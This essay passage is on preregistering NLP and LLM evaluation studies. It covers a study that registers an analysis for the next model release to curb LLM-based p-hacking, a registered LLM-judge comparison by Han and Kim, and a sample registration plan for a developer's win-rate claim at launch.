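Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, found only four papers in the main archive for natural language processing (NLP) that mentioned preregistration. They drafted preregistration questions for several kinds of study. Those for human evaluations cover how the researchers will select the outputs, who the raters are and what training they will get. Test prompts often exist years before a study, but van Miltenburg and colleagues consider it fine to register a plan as long as the models' outputs and scores don't exist yet.

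Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, responded with a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic argues that researchers can explore first and register only what worked, and that a public prediction may make them more determined to confirm it. Søgaard and colleagues would require registration only where a false positive could do serious harm, as in medical or legal software, because other researchers can quickly rerun most NLP experiments and correct mistakes. Nobody outside the company can rerun a launch comparison on hidden prompts, so that reasoning doesn't apply to it.

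*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) splits preregistration into two stages. Researchers register the data and the measure of success before they train a model, then register the finished model before they test it. Six PhD students tried this on a prediction task. When asked what they would do if the test result was disappointing, three described steps that involved going back to the test data.

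By 2026 the main worry was how cheap experiments had become. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can try many setups without leaving a record. Vaccaro is answering economists who see little point in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro proposes a template for reporting exact model versions, complete prompts, the judge's instructions, and the number of prompts and models tried beforehand. Vaccaro also cites the comparison of 193 matched pairs as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but that comparison found neither.

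### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

A preregistration's time stamp is weak evidence that the plan came before the results if the researcher could have run the whole study the day before. To address this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers refine their procedure on current models, then register it with a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the real analysis on the first eligible model released after registration.

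Thomas and colleagues tested the idea by imagining an opportunistic researcher who uses a language model to label texts, and who adjusts the setup until the labels support a desired claim. They built two tasks in which the claim is false:

- **Peer reviews.** The researcher wants to show that some reviews are AI-written. All 100 date from 2020, before chat models were widely available. The trick succeeds if the model labels at least 3% as AI-written.
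- **Food diaries.** The researcher wants to show that a treatment given between two days reduced calorie intake. The 100 pairs of diaries come from people who received no treatment, and the second day was lower in about half of them. The trick succeeds if the model picks the second day at least 53% of the time.

They tried 11 setups on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The setups included leading hints, worked examples, a high temperature and batches of ten texts. Whenever a setup produced a false result, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released.

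| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Usable combinations of model and setup | 197 | 184 |
| False results | 23 (12%) | 44 (24%) |
| False results that could be checked on a later model | 23 | 44 |
| Of these, gone on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |

In the diary task, 27% of false results recurred on the next model, but 24% of all combinations gave a false result. A setup that had given a false result once was therefore hardly more likely than any other to give one again, which suggests that most of these results were specific to one model. In the review task, the figures were 26% and 12%, so some setups had a more lasting effect.

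Thomas and colleagues also followed their protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. GPT-5.4, the model released just before registration, had seven false results, and six of them disappeared. GPT-5.4 wasn't on the registered list of pilot models, so they chose it late, but the choice didn't make their result look better. With GPT-5.3 as the earlier model, all five false results would have disappeared.

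A cunning researcher could register the setup that had given the most extreme result so far, or the one that had worked most often. The protocol still stopped at least 60% of false results in those cases, and at least half when the researcher allowed only one company's models, though some of those samples were small. It didn't make real effects noticeably harder to find. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create a real difference, it showed up about as often with the next model as with a rerun of the same model.

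Preregistration would mean waiting a median of about ten days for the next release. Waiting for a newer model without registering would give much less protection, because four of the six models released after registration still produced a false result under at least one setup, and a researcher who was free to search could have found it.

### What carries over to win rates

An LLM judge can label responses collected before its release, so a developer could register a comparison and commit to using the first eligible judge released afterwards. The developer could not have tuned the instructions to that judge's preferences, and outsiders could confirm this by comparing the registration's time stamp with the judge's release date. The eligibility rule would have to exclude the developer's own models and any others the developer could use before their release.

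A new judge protects only against choices that exploit the old one. If the prompts suit the developer's model, the opponent is weak, or most judges favor the model's long answers, the advantage will remain. Thomas and colleagues tested only two-way labels on 100 items per task, so their percentages may not hold for pairwise comparisons. Researchers could test this by comparing two sets of answers from the same model, for which the expected win rate is 50%, and checking whether setups that produce a "win" with one judge also produce one with the next.

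### One registration in practice

Han and Kim, whose five judges ranked the same models differently, show how a registration works in a study of win rates. They used 1,000 battles for trial runs and kept 4,000 for the real test. In a trial run, a 300-token limit cut off some of the judges' responses, so they raised the limit and repeated the run. They then hashed and froze the judges' prompt, the code that reads the verdicts, the rule for contradictory verdicts, the sample, the hypotheses and the analysis code, and only afterwards requested verdicts on the 4,000 battles.

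Registration made it hard for Han and Kim to play down a failed prediction. If they had not registered a threshold of 0.8, they could have described their median Kendall's tau of 0.67 as good agreement with the voters.

Han and Kim made two changes after the freeze, both after seeing the results from the three Anthropic judges. One changed the majority vote rule, which had required a valid verdict from every judge, so that ties and missing verdicts counted as abstentions. No hypothesis depended on this vote, and they released all the verdicts, so readers can apply either rule.

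Han and Kim's other change was to drop a sixth judge, an open model, because they had not opened an account with a company that could host it. They were right to disclose this, but disclosure doesn't stop researchers from skipping a judge when they like their early results and running it when they don't. Han and Kim's explanation may be true, but readers can't verify it, and they have no verdicts from the sixth judge to analyse.

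Readers can sometimes work out whether the missing judge could have changed a conclusion. Even a perfect sixth judge would have raised the median only to 0.78, so the prediction about tau would still have failed. But if the missing judge had reached the same conclusions as Haiku, the estimated benefit of requiring two judges to agree would have shrunk from about 10 percentage points to 7.

### A sample registration for a launch

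Suppose a developer wants to announce how its new model, A, compares with a rival's model, B. It could register the following plan before generating any answers.

| Item | Registered plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | Judges prefer A to B on English requests to the developer's assistant |
| Earlier runs | Three pilots on 200 other prompts, with two judges; A won 51%, 53% and 56% |
| Prompts | 1,250 random single-message requests from August, after removal of duplicates and personal details; hash attached; no access for the team that trains A |
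| Models | Exact version of each; default settings; no system prompt; 4,096-token limit; one answer per prompt |
| Judge | Exact version of one LLM from a third company; temperature zero; full instructions and code attached |
| Order | Both orders; contradictory verdicts count as a tie |
| Length | No adjustment in the main result; length-controlled win rate and average lengths published beside it |
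| Ties | Half a win |
| Missing verdicts | One retry, then exclusion of the prompt; no claim of a win if more than 5% are missing |
| Sample size | All 1,250 prompts, with no look at the results before the end |
| Primary outcome | Win rate over all prompts; a "win" only if the whole 95% interval is above 50% |
| Secondary outcomes | Win rate in each category; win rate with a second, named judge |
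| Changes | A dated list that states which results the developer had already seen |
| Publication | Every outcome above within 30 days of the last verdict, whether A wins or loses |

With this many prompts, the developer has about an 80% chance of a significant win if A's true win rate is 54%, but only 29% if it is 52%. Other choices in the table would be just as defensible, as long as the developer makes them before it sees the verdicts.

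The developer can also draft its announcement for each possible outcome. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, committed to replacement wording for every claim that might fail, then ran its final test once. Nine of the 13 registered outcomes came out exactly as specified.

### Four objections

Private pilot runs are the most serious problem. A developer can try ten setups, register the best one and rerun it on new prompts. The rerun removes the luck but keeps any real advantage the setup gives the developer's model. In the opening section's example, which compared two equally good models under ten setups that truly differed, the best result averaged a 54.9% win rate. A registered repeat of that setup on fresh prompts of the same kind would still average 54.4%.

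The sample plan therefore lists earlier runs. A developer could leave some out, but Vaccaro argues that a written record makes lying riskier. Using a judge model released after registration would also remove any part of the advantage that came from one judge's preferences.

Frequent model releases are easier to handle. The plan can give a rule for choosing the rival's model instead of naming it, such as the newest model the rival sells on the day of the test. The developer can settle the prompts, judge and scoring while its own model is still in training, and add the model's final version to the plan later, as Hofman and colleagues suggest. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes software that checks the model's version after every request and stops if it has changed. If a launch can't wait ten days for a new judge, the developer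 can publish the current judge's result first and add the new judge's result later.

Developers can register a plan without revealing commercial secrets, because the plan can stay private until launch and include only a fingerprint of the prompts. But a developer could privately register ten plans and reveal only the one that worked. According to van Miltenburg and colleagues, AsPredicted lets authors keep a plan private indefinitely, while OSF limits this to four years. Thomas and colleagues add that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans. Ten plans for ten different judges may not look like duplicates, so OSF's automatic publication is the better safeguard, but four years is too long for readers of a launch announcement to wait.

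Nobody makes developers register their plans or follow them. Vaccaro wants conferences, journals and funding agencies to encourage or require registration, but developers can announce a model without going through any of them. A large customer or a leaderboard's operator could ask for a registered plan. An outside evaluator could agree, before the test, to publish the result whatever it is, which would come close to a registered report. Someone would still have to check the announcement against the plan, since Claesen and colleagues found many undisclosed changes even in papers that had earned a preregistration badge.

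### Publishing every reasonable setup instead

A developer that publishes its results under every reasonable setup, as in a multiverse analysis, has less opportunity to pick one. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reports the results of a social science study under 960 combinations of choices. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to sway later estimates. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

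Reporting win rates from many setups shows whether the winner depends on the judge or the scoring rule, which a single registered number cannot show. Thomas and colleagues object that researchers still decide which setups to include, so a result can look stable only because they left out the setups that would have contradicted it. For example, a developer could publish 36 win rates and omit the one judge that ranks its rival higher.

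Vaccaro suggests combining the two methods by registering the full list of setups and the rule for summarising them. A developer might name three judges from different companies and two scores for each, with and without length control, and make the average of the six its headline figure. If the average is 53% but the six win rates range from 47% to 58%, the developer can still announce a win, but readers will see that the rival won under at least one setup the developer had called reasonable.
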